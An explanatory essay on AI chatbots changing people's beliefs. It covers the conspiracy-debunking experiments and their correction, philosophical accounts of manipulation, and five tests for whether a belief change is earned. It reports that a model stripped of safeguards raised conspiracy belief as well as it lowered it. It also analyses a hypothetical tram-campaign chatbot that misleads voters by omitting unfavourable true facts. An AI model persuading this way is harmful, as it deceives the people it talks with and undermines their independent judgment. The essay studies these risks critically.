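# When an AI argues people into new beliefs: has it earned the change?

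## The experiments and the worry about unearned beliefs

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that produce text and can hold a conversation in ordinary language. In recent years, psychologists and political scientists have run experiments in which a model argues with people for a few minutes, and the people report how strongly they believe something before and after. Their beliefs often change, including some that researchers had thought almost impossible to change. The results bear on an older philosophical question about whether a view that someone takes over from an adviser is really their own.

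One participant in the best-known of these experiments believed that aliens had visited a shopping mall in Miami. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reprints the participant's conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, the OpenAI model used in the experiment. The participant cited a video of what looked like an alien and a police response that seemed far too large for a fight among juveniles. GPT-4 Turbo replied that police often turn out in force when a situation might escalate, that video can mislead, and that a real encounter would have drawn the attention of scientists everywhere. The participant objected that the police had arrested no one, even though a photo showed officers all around a figure, and asked why the place was so lit up. The model replied that officers use bright lights to see and may have held someone briefly before letting them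 go. The participant conceded, "Perhaps it was truly just an overblown altercation." They rated their belief at 78 out of 100 before the conversation and 12 afterwards.

Most people moved much less. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported that such conversations cut belief by about a fifth on average among 2,190 American believers, with no sign of recovery two months later. Those figures are provisional. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the team found inconsistent screening and a merging error in its public dataset. The team says the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and substantive size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his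 students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

Psychologists had mostly expected facts not to persuade conspiracy believers, because the leading theories hold that a conspiracy belief satisfies a need for control, certainty, security or uniqueness and ties the believer to a group. People who want a belief to be true for these reasons should find ways to discount evidence against it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Costello and colleagues suspected instead that standard rebuttals fail because they miss the particular evidence each believer has in mind. Believers often know more about their theory than the skeptics who argue with them, but a language model can answer each believer's evidence directly.

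The Miami transcript is a slightly awkward example of this. The model offered possibilities, most of them sensible, and general remarks about police practice that the participant couldn't check during the conversation, but it reported nothing about what had happened at the mall. The participant may have seen for themselves that the alien story was weak, or they may have taken the word of a fluent and patient source, and a rating of 12 is consistent with either explanation.

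### The unearned-belief worry

The version of the worry that deserves an answer applies even if the source is always right. If millions of people take their views from a few AI systems, those views may be true and still not be their own. People who hold a view in this way cannot really answer for it, because they don't understand why it is true, what would count against it, or how to extend it to the next case.

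People have argued this point most forcefully about moral advice. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, consider "artificial moral advisors", AI systems that would help people to act better. A user who follows such a system's recommendations without learning the reasons for them might do the right thing every day. But without the system, the user would be back where they started, having gained no moral understanding. Their own judgment may also weaken from lack of use, much as people who always navigate by GPS lose their sense of direction.

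Philosophers first made this complaint about human advisers. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, give the example of someone who believes that eating meat is immoral solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. Critics have argued that such deference limits moral growth, keeps people from contributing to their moral community, and is inauthentic or lacks virtue. Hardly anyone objects when a person accepts on a physicist's word that matter has more than four phases. So the worry applies most to moral and political views, where people expect one another to have reasons, and much less to matters of fact, such as whether aliens came to Miami.

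The scale of AI use makes factual beliefs a concern again. A friend with firm opinions influences a few people, and other people have other friends. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) points out that most users of language models rely on the same few, so an update to one model could push many people's beliefs in the same direction at once. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its model Claude should behave, raises the same concern. Because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them toward its own views could have "an outsized effect on society", and Anthropic names "a homogenization of views" as something to avoid. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the concern to morality. It argues that optimizing a model for one moral objective is already a moral commitment,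 which the millions who consult the model inherit "without ever making it".

Some evidence suggests that the shared advice would be narrow. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the judgments of models and people on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models agree with people when people agree with one another, but when people are divided, the models don't reflect the division and rely on a smaller set of values than people do. Prompting a model to consider a wider range of values closes much of the gap, but users would have to know to ask for this.

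Guingrich and colleagues propose that "belief offloading" occurs when a person comes to a belief because of an AI's output, reasons or acts on it, and keeps thinking in line with that output. This seems too broad as a test of whether a belief is one's own, since a participant who followed a good argument, changed their mind and stayed changed would meet every condition. Their later distinction between delegating research and handing over the belief itself works better. Having an AI collate the arguments for and against a policy before deciding only delegates the research. But someone who endorses a claim mainly because the AI endorsed it has handed over the belief. They no longer believe "for reasons one recognizes as one's own", and may not notice, because the belief can still feel self-authored.

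There is also experimental evidence for this scenario. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice influenced people's moral judgments whether or not it came with a justification. The same was true when the experimenters attributed the advice to a moral advisor instead of a chatbot, which suggests that people are generally ready to go along with advice. In their 2026 experiments, Landes and colleagues found that a model's moral recommendation was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although patently absurd reasons may have put people off.

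### Two readings of the experiments

Much of this worry is about advice that only states a conclusion. *AI as IA* (2025) describes the complaint that a moral adviser serves up the end result of reasoning "on a plate", and responds that users can override the advice, or follow it only after carefully considering the justification. In a debunking conversation, the model argues against a conspiracy theory, so what it offers is almost entirely justification.

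*Rage against the authority machines* gives an example of why that could matter. Rahij and Sonja are deciding whether to go for a walk. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window so that she looks for herself. She ends up with the same true belief either way, but if she has looked, it no longer depends on Rahij. Landes and colleagues add that pointing works even when the person pointing is insincere. For example, a coworker who keeps joking that Sonja botched her statistics may lead her to check them and find a real mistake. On this account, pointing by a language model can work even if the model doesn't believe what it writes, or doesn't believe anything.

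The hopeful interpretation of the experiments, which may be called the reasons reading, is that the models presented evidence, and the participants weighed it and changed their minds because of it. If so, this kind of dialogue would answer the worry about unearned beliefs. It would also count as what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls rational persuasion, the use of honest and rational arguments so that people "authentically endorse their new beliefs". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds the condition that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny.

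Costello and colleagues (2024) lean this way. The model mostly supplied evidence and alternative explanations, and they take the durability of the change as a sign that participants thought the arguments through. "This research indicates that evidence matters much more than we thought it did," Pennycook said in MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024). In the same issue of *Science* as the study, Bonnefon and Bago's *Generative AI as a tool for truth* (2024) welcomed it as evidence that a technology better known for spreading misinformation can be beneficial. A follow-up experiment, *Just the facts*, varied the conversations in eight ways, and the effect persisted in most of them.

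The channel reading of the same results is much more worrying. If conversation with a model is good at changing beliefs through reasons, it is also good at spreading whatever views the model's training left in it or an operator instructs it to argue for. People can often tell whether an argument is coherent, but they are much less able to tell whether its premises are true, and in these conversations many of the premises come from the model. The participant with the Miami theory, for example, had no direct way to check them.

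Costello and colleagues themselves said a key outstanding question was whether AI-based rational persuasion works as well for false content as for true content, and noted that lies might even make arguments more compelling. Two years later, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that a model with its safeguards removed was as effective at raising people's belief in conspiracies as at lowering it.

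How long a belief lasts does not show which reading is right. A belief should last if someone has thought through the argument for it, but also if they have offloaded it, since Guingrich and colleagues make lasting alignment with the AI's output one of their conditions for offloading. Showing that facts do the persuading would not settle the question either, because a channel may work perfectly well with facts that merely sound plausible. It would be more informative to test whether the effect depends on the facts being true and on people being able to tell. This is also why earned influence, a change of belief that happens because a person weighs good reasons and accepts them, needs five tests rather than one.

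Both readings can be partly right. A person may reason carefully from premises they took on trust, and Landes and colleagues allow that deference and attention to reasons often work together in a single change of mind.

### How the experiments measure a change of belief

Participants in the 2024 study first described a conspiracy theory in their own words and gave their evidence for it. The model summarized the description in one sentence, which served as the participant's focal belief. Participants rated that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"), then rated it again after the conversation.

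If a person's rating goes from 80 to 64, it has fallen by 16 points, or 20 percent. The same 16 points would be 32 percent of a rating that started at 50. A group's average would fall from 80 to 64 if everyone in it made that change, but also if four people in five stayed at 80 and the fifth dropped to 0, so an average fall of 20 percent doesn't mean that one person in five gave up the belief. A person at 64 still leans toward believing the theory.

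Part of any fall in belief may have nothing to do with the arguments. The study kept only people who leaned toward believing their theory, and some of them will have given an unusually high first rating and a more typical second one. To account for this, the researchers randomly assigned 60 percent of participants to a model that argued against their theory. The other 40 percent had a conversation of the same format about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so any later difference between them beyond chance must come from the conversations. If the control group falls from 80 to 79 while the other group falls from 80 to 64, the effect is 15 points, not 16.

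Other studies use other scales, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. The result is an SD effect, which many papers write as *d*. In the version that Costello and colleagues use,

*d* = (change in the treatment group − change in the control group) ÷ SD of the ratings before the conversation.

An effect of 15 points equals 1.0 SD if the SD is 15 points, but only 0.6 if the SD is 25. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and the reported *d* of 1.15 implies an SD of only about 15 points. People who all believe something will bunch together on the scale. In a sample of the general public, which includes skeptics as well as believers, the same fall in points would probably be smaller in SDs.

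The average effect of 16.8 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 13.8 to 19.7. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval the same way each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true average effect. Having more participants makes the interval narrower. An interval from −2 to 30 would include zero, so it would leave open the possibility that the conversations have no effect. The interval applies only to the average, so it is consistent with much larger individual changes, such as the 66-point fall in one person's belief about the Miami aliens.

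Finally, the system prompt is a set of instructions that a model's operator places before the conversation and that users do not normally see. In the 2024 study, it contained a description of the setting, an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the participant out of the belief, and the participant's theory, reasons and initial rating. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI but seem not to have known its aim, since Rand told Nieman Lab that the team did announce the aim in a later experiment, where the conversations worked just as well. Whoever writes the system prompt chooses which side the model argues. With that one instruction changed, the same set-up would argue for the conspiracy theory, unless the model's safeguards prevented it.

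## What would make a change of belief earned

An operator who instructs a model to persuade people may still produce a conversation full of good evidence, so the instruction alone doesn't settle whether a change of belief is earned. Philosophers have argued for a long time about where legitimate persuasion ends, mostly with human persuaders in mind. Their work suggests five tests:

1. The reasons test: reasons bring about the change, rather than pressure, concealment, repetition or bare authority.
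2. The motive test: the persuader offers the reasons because they are good.
3. The truth test: the change would not have happened if the case had been false.
4. The grasp test: the person understands how the reasons support the belief.
5. The openness test: the person knows that someone is trying to persuade them, can answer back, and can leave.

The list draws on philosophers who disagree with one another, and every test on it has critics.

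### Reasons rather than pressure

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described an ideal discussion as one in which people yield only to reasons, or to the "unforced force of the better argument". Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, uses the phrase to describe how voters and policymakers ought to change their minds, and adds that the ideal works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

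The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives an example of what the ideal excludes. Irving has tried to persuade Tonya with reasons to do what he wants, and failed. He could now charm her into wanting to please him, or make her feel guilty about her own preference. Either might work, but neither has any bearing on whether his plan is better than hers.

Cases like this have led many philosophers to hold that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's ability to reason. Gorin (2014) describes this view in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* and rejects it. Here, reasoning means revising beliefs logically, weighing options against one's own values, adjusting to new information, and acting on the result. A brainwasher bypasses this ability altogether. Politicians who frighten the public before proposing a security law subvert it, because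 fearful people give too much weight to safety.

Gorin also describes a doctor, Rasmussin, whose 90-year-old patient insists on an expensive treatment that he considers futile. He tells her that 10 percent of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90 percent do, and she decides it is too risky. The two statements contain the same information, but she would have kept demanding the treatment if he had given the survival rate. The wording changed her mind, so the change seems to fail the reasons test.

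A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented, such as making a pension plan the default, that steers people without removing any option. Critics object that nudges bypass reasoning. Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that well-designed nudges give people reasons, because a default or a choice of wording often works as an implicit recommendation, and it is rational to be guided by recommendations. In one experiment he discusses, 54 percent of lung specialists said they would order a CT scan for a patient with certain symptoms. Of other specialists told that the scan had already been ordered, only 29 percent cancelled it. The researchers attributed this to bias, reasoning that only the clinical facts should matter. Levy replies that another doctor's judgment is evidence too. *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017) extends the point to testimony in general, arguing that people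 very plausibly evolved to weigh a claim partly by its source and that doing so is part of reasoning well.

If Levy is right, the reasons test can't simply exclude a source's influence. Someone who accepts a model's claim because the model has usually been right is responding to a reason. But it still matters whether the model's reputation or its arguments persuaded them, because its reputation supports everything it writes equally, including its mistakes.

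Levy accepts that nudges can also give people bad reasons, and that such nudges undermine autonomy much as lies do. This may best describe what happened to Rasmussin's patient. If she heard his wording as a recommendation, she presumably thought he was advising her on her chances, when he actually wanted to save scarce resources without an argument. She may have reasoned well from what he gave her. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, describes the general worry that a designer can rely on people who reason well to guide themselves toward the designer's ends. One has to look at the persuader to find the problem in such a case.

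### Reasons offered because they are good

Gorin's main argument is that someone can manipulate people using only good reasons and sound arguments. Suppose a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To build trust, he spends those months giving the friend sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims that are easy to verify. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If the friend later found the plan in the man's journal, they could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating them all along, even though everything he had said was true and his arguments were sound.

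Gorin's political example is a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming. She knows voters would reject her emissions policies, so she commissions polls, adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin thinks the candidate manipulated the people who voted for her, even if the popular policies were also the right ones.

The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that manipulators care about reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and concluded that they pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin points out that this doesn't follow, because sometimes a good reason is the best lever.

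Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* turns the idea into a definition. A persuader wants people to change because they appreciate the reasons for changing. A manipulator uses whatever method works and is indifferent to whether it reveals reasons to the other person. (*Rethinking Manipulation* explains that Klenk first called this "carelessness" but dropped the word because it suggested that manipulators are lazy.) If the chosen method had not revealed any reasons, a persuader would have switched to another, while a manipulator would have carried on as long as it worked.

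This definition suits language models unusually well because it concerns what an influencer would do in different circumstances, which researchers can create. They can apply it without settling whether a model has motives. Klenk suggests that researchers could use causal models in this way to detect manipulation, and acknowledges that people can manipulate without consciously meaning to.

The definition has trouble with persuaders who have no choice of method. Klenk imagines someone who can influence Mr. Spock only by sending him written proofs. A proof always reveals reasons to Spock, so the sender can never show indifference by choosing another method. But Klenk thinks the sender could still be manipulating him. To cover such cases, Klenk adds a second condition, that the chosen method would have revealed reasons. A proof meets that condition too, so the definition still seems not to count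 the sender as a manipulator. An operator who instructs a model to persuade only with accurate claims puts the model in roughly the sender's position. Its good behavior may reflect that limit rather than a preference for good reasons.

The motive test matters when the listener can't check the argument. They are then relying on what the persuader would have said if the facts had been different, and a persuader who uses good reasons only because they work will drop them when something else works better. An argument that the listener can check is as good as its premises and its logic, whoever offers it and why. Listeners can benefit whatever the persuader's motive. The friend in Gorin's example gained two months of true beliefs, and Landes and colleagues' joking coworker leads Sonja to find a real mistake in her statistics. Klenk doesn't require benevolence, so a marketer who puts up a poster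 about a medicine's real benefits need not care about the goals of everyone who reads it.

### Whether truth makes a difference

A change of belief passes the truth test if it would not have happened if the case were false. Marin (2024, *Philosophy & Technology*) gives an example of how easily a change can fail this test. Someone reads arguments for and against a diet but can't judge which are stronger, so something minor decides what they believe, such as which side they read first. Some definitions would count this as rational persuasion because the person changed their mind after reading reasons, but they could just as easily have ended up on the other side.

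A little probability shows what is at stake. Suppose that a listener accepts a true case with probability *t* and a false case with probability *f*. Once they have accepted a case,

odds that it is true = (odds that the model argues for something true) × *t*/*f*.

If the model argues for true claims nine times in ten, the odds that a given claim is true start at 9 to 1. If the listener is equally likely to accept true and false claims, *t*/*f* is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. The listener will usually be right, but only because the model usually is. If the listener is three times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one, the odds rise to 27 to 1.

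Now suppose a new operator has the model argue for falsehoods nine times in ten. The undiscerning listener will be wrong about 90 percent of what they accept, and the discerning listener about 75 percent. A fair amount of discernment therefore offers only modest protection against a bad source.

A belief can be reasonable without being earned. A juror who believes an expertly forged document has done nothing wrong, and a doctor who prescribes the medicine that the evidence favors has good reasons even if it turns out to have unexpected side effects. Such cases make the truth test look too strict, but it becomes more realistic when applied to the whole process that produced the belief, including the persuader. A patient who can't read clinical trials may depend on a doctor who can, and who would have given different advice if the trials had come out differently. The patient's belief then depends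 on the truth through the doctor.

A model could play the same role if it reliably refused to argue for false claims. But the person's belief would then be only as dependable as that refusal, which an operator or developer could remove without the person noticing any difference in the conversation.

### Grasping the reasons

The grasp test comes from a debate about moral testimony, which means taking someone's word on a moral question. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses someone whose only reason for believing that eating meat is wrong is that a friend says so.

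Hills thinks that this person lacks moral understanding, which she defines as a set of abilities. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because it supports farms that cause too much suffering. Someone who understands this accepts both the conclusion and the reason for it, and in suitable circumstances can:

- follow another person's explanation of why eating meat is wrong;
- explain it in their own words;
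- conclude from the facts about suffering that eating meat is wrong;
- draw a similar conclusion from similar facts, for instance about eggs from badly treated hens;
- give the right reason when they hear only the conclusion about meat;
- give the right reason for the similar conclusion about eggs.

Understanding in this sense also requires truth. If eating meat is not wrong, nobody can understand why it is wrong. People generally have to develop the abilities through practice, as they do when learning to ride a bike, and can't acquire them just by taking another person's word.

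These abilities help people judge the next case correctly. Hills also thinks they affect the moral worth of an action. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told them to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

It is hard to explain why deference should be worse on moral questions than on factual ones. One possible explanation is that there are no moral truths to learn, but then people should give up making moral judgments, and instead they feel they should make up their own minds. Another is that moral experts are hard to identify and often disagree. Hills replies that this gives people just as much reason to doubt their own judgment. Her own explanation is that a good person responds to moral reasons directly, without relying on somebody else's verdict. She also discusses the view of Robert Howell, who focuses on character. Someone who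 learns from a friend that they should give to the needy may know that it is right but feel no inclination to do it, because the judgment isn't connected to their other feelings and beliefs. Hills points out that this can also happen to people who reach the judgment on their own.

According to Hills, Paulina Sliwa defends moral testimony by arguing that the examples used against it seem odd for reasons other than the reliance on testimony. Some involve people who don't know that killing the innocent is wrong, which is alarming however they find out. Others concern questions such as meat-eating, on which people disagree so much that it would be unreasonable to treat anyone as a reliable source. And people who ask for moral instruction may be trying to avoid responsibility. When these features are absent, Sliwa sees nothing wrong with relying on a trustworthy person, even without understanding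 their reasons.

Karen Jones's example of Peter, which Hills also discusses, is a good case for relying on moral testimony. Peter is sincerely opposed to sexism but bad at recognizing it, and he often can't see why the women he knows call a particular man sexist. Jones thinks he should take their word for it. If he waited until he understood, he would keep getting it wrong. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives people at most knowledge, not understanding, but argues that this makes it less than ideal rather than bad. Ignoring a reliable source wouldn't give people understanding either.

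Hills herself concludes that trusting moral testimony is rarely ideal but not always unacceptable. The defenders therefore seem right that a belief can fail the grasp test and still be rational, true and worth having. But such a belief isn't earned in the relevant sense, since Peter still couldn't say why the next man's remark is sexist.

A conversation may earn a change of belief better than a verdict does. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony that people merely defer to from testimony in which speaker and listener cooperate, and argues that cooperative testimony can give people moral understanding. In a long exchange with a model, a person can at least ask for another example or say that a step doesn't follow.

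On purely factual questions, the grasp test can be much weaker, and it matters most that the belief depends on the truth. Political opinions usually involve both factual and moral questions. A voter can reasonably take an economist's word for how much a tax would raise, but most people expect voters to decide for themselves whether it would be fair.

### Knowing about the attempt

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Hugh Breakey (2023) describes Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob doubt her position, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation". Anna gives Bob only accurate reasons for a conclusion she sincerely believes, but she deliberately withholds true evidence that he would have considered important,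 and he has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it.

Breakey argues that Anna's method fails a "sunlight test", because it wouldn't work if Bob understood what she was doing and had to agree to it. The method also leaves Bob with a fragile belief. If he comes across the missing facts later, he will have no answer to them, and he may stop trusting Anna as well.

Breakey doesn't expect everyone to present every side. A speaker with five minutes can use them for the most important points. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some information from them, and customers know that salespeople are there to sell. A person who expects a one-sided case can discount it, look elsewhere or decline to listen, which is why the openness test includes the listener's ability to answer back and leave. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* explains that the debate over nudging has come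 to center on the similar question of whether a nudge is transparent, rational and easy to resist.

But openness isn't enough. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, points out that manipulation is sometimes overt. In one of Klenk's examples, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Carola knows exactly what he is trying to do, but he is still manipulating her. Disclosure also helps only if people can act on it, and a warning that a source is one-sided doesn't tell them what the other side is.

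### Can giving reasons be disrespectful?

Rational persuasion has traditionally been the respectful alternative to manipulation. John Stuart Mill objected to compelling people for their own good but, as Cholbi (2016) notes, allowed reasoning with them, persuading them and even entreating them. Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that giving someone reasons can still be paternalistic if it comes from distrust in their ability to recognize or weigh the reasons themselves, and that it can be insulting and intrusive.

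Suppose a woman has thought carefully about a job offer and decided to turn it down. Her brother doesn't trust her to have weighed it properly, so he emails her a long, well-argued case for accepting. The arguments may all be sound, and they may even change her mind, but she could reasonably resent the email.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong here. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees with Tsai that rational persuasion can be objectionable, but holds that it is wrong when it goes against the person's will. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, the paternalism is epistemic, meaning roughly that it interferes with someone's inquiry in order to improve their beliefs. But Galley (2026) argues in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that engaging people with reasons is an essential way of recognizing them as rational agents. On that view, the brother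 might insult his sister more by deciding that she can't be persuaded than by arguing with her.

Tsai's argument is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to use language models to correct other people's beliefs, because the usual motive is the thought that those people have judged the evidence badly. But the argument seems to be more about whether to start the conversation than about the resulting belief. The woman could still have thought through her new view of the job and be able to defend it. Tsai's concern therefore fits best within the openness test. A person who asked for the argument, or who can end it easily, has much less to resent than someone a model argues with uninvited.

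### One case and five tests

Suppose a town is about to vote on building a tram line. The campaign for the tram runs a chatbot and instructs it to persuade voters using only accurate claims. Dana, who is undecided, asks it about the plan. The chatbot replies, accurately, that the national government would pay half the construction costs, and that in three similar towns more people rode the tram than planners had forecast. It leaves out that in four other towns far fewer people rode it than forecast, and that the town would have to cover any operating losses. Dana can't check any of this before the vote. She asks a few questions, gets accurate answers, and goes from 50 to 70 on a 100-point scale of support.

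Her change of mind probably passes the reasons test. She considered the grant and the passenger numbers, which are relevant to the decision, and changed her mind because of them. It would fail the test if the chatbot's recommendation, without any reasons, would have changed her view just as much.

It fails the motive test. The instruction limits the model to accurate claims, but the model chooses among them for their effect on Dana. It would have mentioned the other four towns if they had helped the case.

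If the model follows its instruction, Dana's premises pass the truth test, because the model would not have cited the three towns had their trams done badly. Her conclusion fails the test because almost any proposal has a few true points in its favor. The model could have made a similar case for a terrible tram line, and Dana would have had no way to tell. This comes close to paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. Thomas Mitchell, a philosopher at Oxford, describes a further risk, which is that a communicator who selects which audience sees which arguments can mislead people using only rational persuasion. The campaign's model could tell Dana about passengers and her neighbor about cleaner air, and neither would see the argument given to the other.

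Dana does fairly well on the grasp test at first. She can follow the argument, put it in her own words and explain why the grant matters. But if her neighbor mentions the four other towns, she will have no reply, like Bob. Asked about a tram in another town, she would probably look at construction grants and passenger forecasts and overlook running costs. Understanding this argument for the tram doesn't equip her to judge whether the town should build it.

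Whether the chatbot passes the openness test depends on the web page around it. If the campaign's name and aim are at the top, Dana knows to expect one side and can ask for the other. If the campaign presents the chatbot as a neutral voter guide, she has no reason to do either, and the case looks much like Breakey's rational manipulation. The main difference is that Breakey's persuader sincerely believes the conclusion, while it is unclear whether the model believes anything. This difference hardly helps the campaign, since Klenk's account of manipulation doesn't depend on what the persuader believes.

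The campaign could fix most of these problems by telling the model to give Dana the best points on both sides. Her conclusion would then depend much more on whether the tram was a good idea, even though no single claim would be more accurate than before.

### What a study would have to measure

Belief ratings before and after a conversation, with a control group, can show that the conversation changed people's minds, but each of the five tests requires evidence beyond these ratings.

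| Test | What researchers would compare or record | What would count toward a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The same claim with strong reasons, weak reasons and no reasons; the same reasons from different sources | Strong reasons move people further, whoever gives them |
| Motive | What the model does when a misleading argument would work better than a sound one, and whether it raises good points against its own side | The model keeps to sound arguments even when this makes it less persuasive |
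| Truth | Equally capable models arguing for true and for false claims, including false claims with some true points in their favor | People accept the true claims much more often |
| Grasp | Whether people can later explain the belief, apply the reasons to a new case and answer an objection | People do better than others who heard only the conclusion |
| Openness | Whether people know the model's aim, how freely they object, and whether they can stop without losing their payment | The effect survives a plain statement of the aim |

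To test motive, researchers would need evidence from the model's behavior, because even a perfect record of what participants thought and felt would not show what the model would have written in other circumstances. To test truth, comparing accurate and inaccurate statements would miss Dana's problem, so researchers would also need conversations in which every statement is accurate but the conclusion is wrong.

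The grasp test is probably the hardest to run well, because people can repeat a model's explanation without understanding it. Researchers can learn more by asking about a new case. If someone now thinks that eating meat is wrong because of the suffering on farms, researchers could describe one farm where animals raised for meat suffer very little and another where hens kept for eggs suffer a great deal. A person who had grasped the reason would become less sure that eating meat from the first farm is wrong, and more worried about eating eggs from the second.

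## Trials with people who believe conspiracy theories

The debunking trials mostly measure how much a rating changes, and none was designed around the five tests. Conspiracy theories are still a good place to start because the participants already hold the belief before the conversation. For most of the theories, there is also little serious doubt about which answer is right, so it is at least clear which direction of change is an improvement.

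### The 2024 study

Costello and colleagues ran their first experiment over four days in January 2024, with American adults from an online platform that pays people to take surveys. Quotas matched the sample to the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants first rated 15 popular but false conspiracy theories and three true ones. Then they answered an open question: "What is a significant conspiracy theory that you find credible and compelling?" They also described the evidence or events that had first convinced them, and how they reconciled that evidence with the accepted explanation.

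GPT-4 Turbo received these answers as the participant's opening message. The researchers told it to "very effectively persuade" the participant and to use simple language, but didn't specify a method. It couldn't search the internet, and its replies had no length limit. Many were hundreds of words long, with headings and lists, and each appeared all at once after a loading screen. Three rounds took 8.4 minutes on average, and participants must have spent much of that time reading.

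The Los Angeles Times (2024) gives an example of what participants read. One believed that someone had killed Princess Diana so that Prince Charles could remarry, and the model pointed out that his second wedding came eight years after the car crash. This argument is better than any in the Miami conversation because anyone can check the two dates, and they make the supposed motive less plausible. They don't rule it out, since a conspirator could have been willing to wait.

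Belief fell by 21.4 percent in the treatment group and 1.0 percent in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale (1.15 SD). Only 2.4 percent of the control group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 27.4 percent of the treatment group, so nearly three in four people in the treatment group still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false.

The researchers worried that asking people to rate 15 theories at the start might have suggested some of them to participants. About 72 percent of the people who completed the opening questions counted as believers, whereas earlier surveys had put the figure at no more than half of Americans. In the second experiment, they dropped the list, explained what a conspiracy theory is, and asked whether participants found any compelling. They also disabled copying and pasting to prevent participants from using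 chatbot-written answers. This time 65 percent counted as believers, and belief fell by 12.3 points more than in the control group (95 percent interval 10.1 to 14.7), or 0.79 SD. In a third sample, from a supplier whose respondents tend to pay less attention, the difference was 11.0 points, or 0.53 SD.

A model wrote the sentence that participants rated, and it often included the participant's evidence, so a person who gave up one piece of that evidence might lower the rating while still believing the theory. Costello and colleagues could check this for 303 people whose theory closely resembled one of the 15 standard ones. When these people rated the standard wording, their belief still fell by 12.0 points more than the control group's. *Just the facts* includes a more direct check, a condition in which the rated sentence left out the participant's evidence. Belief fell by 13.3 points in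 that condition, slightly more than the 10.9 points with the usual sentence.

The study's results for deeply committed believers are less impressive than its abstract suggests. Strong commitment seems to weaken the effect, though not eliminate it. The more important people considered a theory to their understanding of the world, the less they moved. Those who chose the highest level of importance moved by 5.8 points, less than half the overall effect, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. People who endorsed nearly all of the 15 standard theories moved more (9.1 points), as did those whose theory concerned fraud in the 2020 presidential election (10.6) or the COVID-19 pandemic (11.8). In the second experiment of *Just the facts*, the effect was 9.8 points among people who called their theory very or extremely important and 14.7 among everyone else, a gap that could be due to chance. The participants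 who reported the most agreement from friends and family moved by 7.3 points.

A professional fact-checker examined all 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made in a set of example conversations covering the 11 main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false, and found no political slant. This is reassuring, but the conversations were examples the researchers considered representative, and even a random sample with one failure in 128 claims would be consistent with an error rate of about 4 percent. The fact-checker also assessed each claim separately, and accurate claims can add up to a misleading case, as in the tram example. That matters less here because the conclusion was usually right too.

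### The correction

*Science* published its expression of concern in June 2026. Four months earlier, the paper had won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, which the journal's publisher awards. Retraction Watch reported that the researchers had brought the problems to the journal themselves in May.

The accepted manuscript shows some of the trouble with screening, as its counts of the participants analyzed in the first experiment are inconsistent. One count is 72.2 percent of 1,055, which is 762, and another is 774. Subtracting each exclusion the manuscript lists from the 1,190 people who began the survey leaves 753.

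On September 29, 2026, the researchers added corrected files to the public dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). After screening, 748 records remain from the first experiment and 1,346 from the second. The primary analyses now include 2,044 people who gave a rating both before and after the conversation, down from 2,190 in the article. One new file covers people who had taken part more than once. The revised abstract still reports a reduction in belief of about 20 percent, along with the article's other main findings.

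The correction also resolves a mismatch between the article and its code. The article described its main regressions as using robust standard errors, which allow for ratings that are more spread out in one group than in another. The original code computed ordinary standard errors, and the corrected analysis keeps them. The choice of standard errors affects the width of the intervals but not the estimates.

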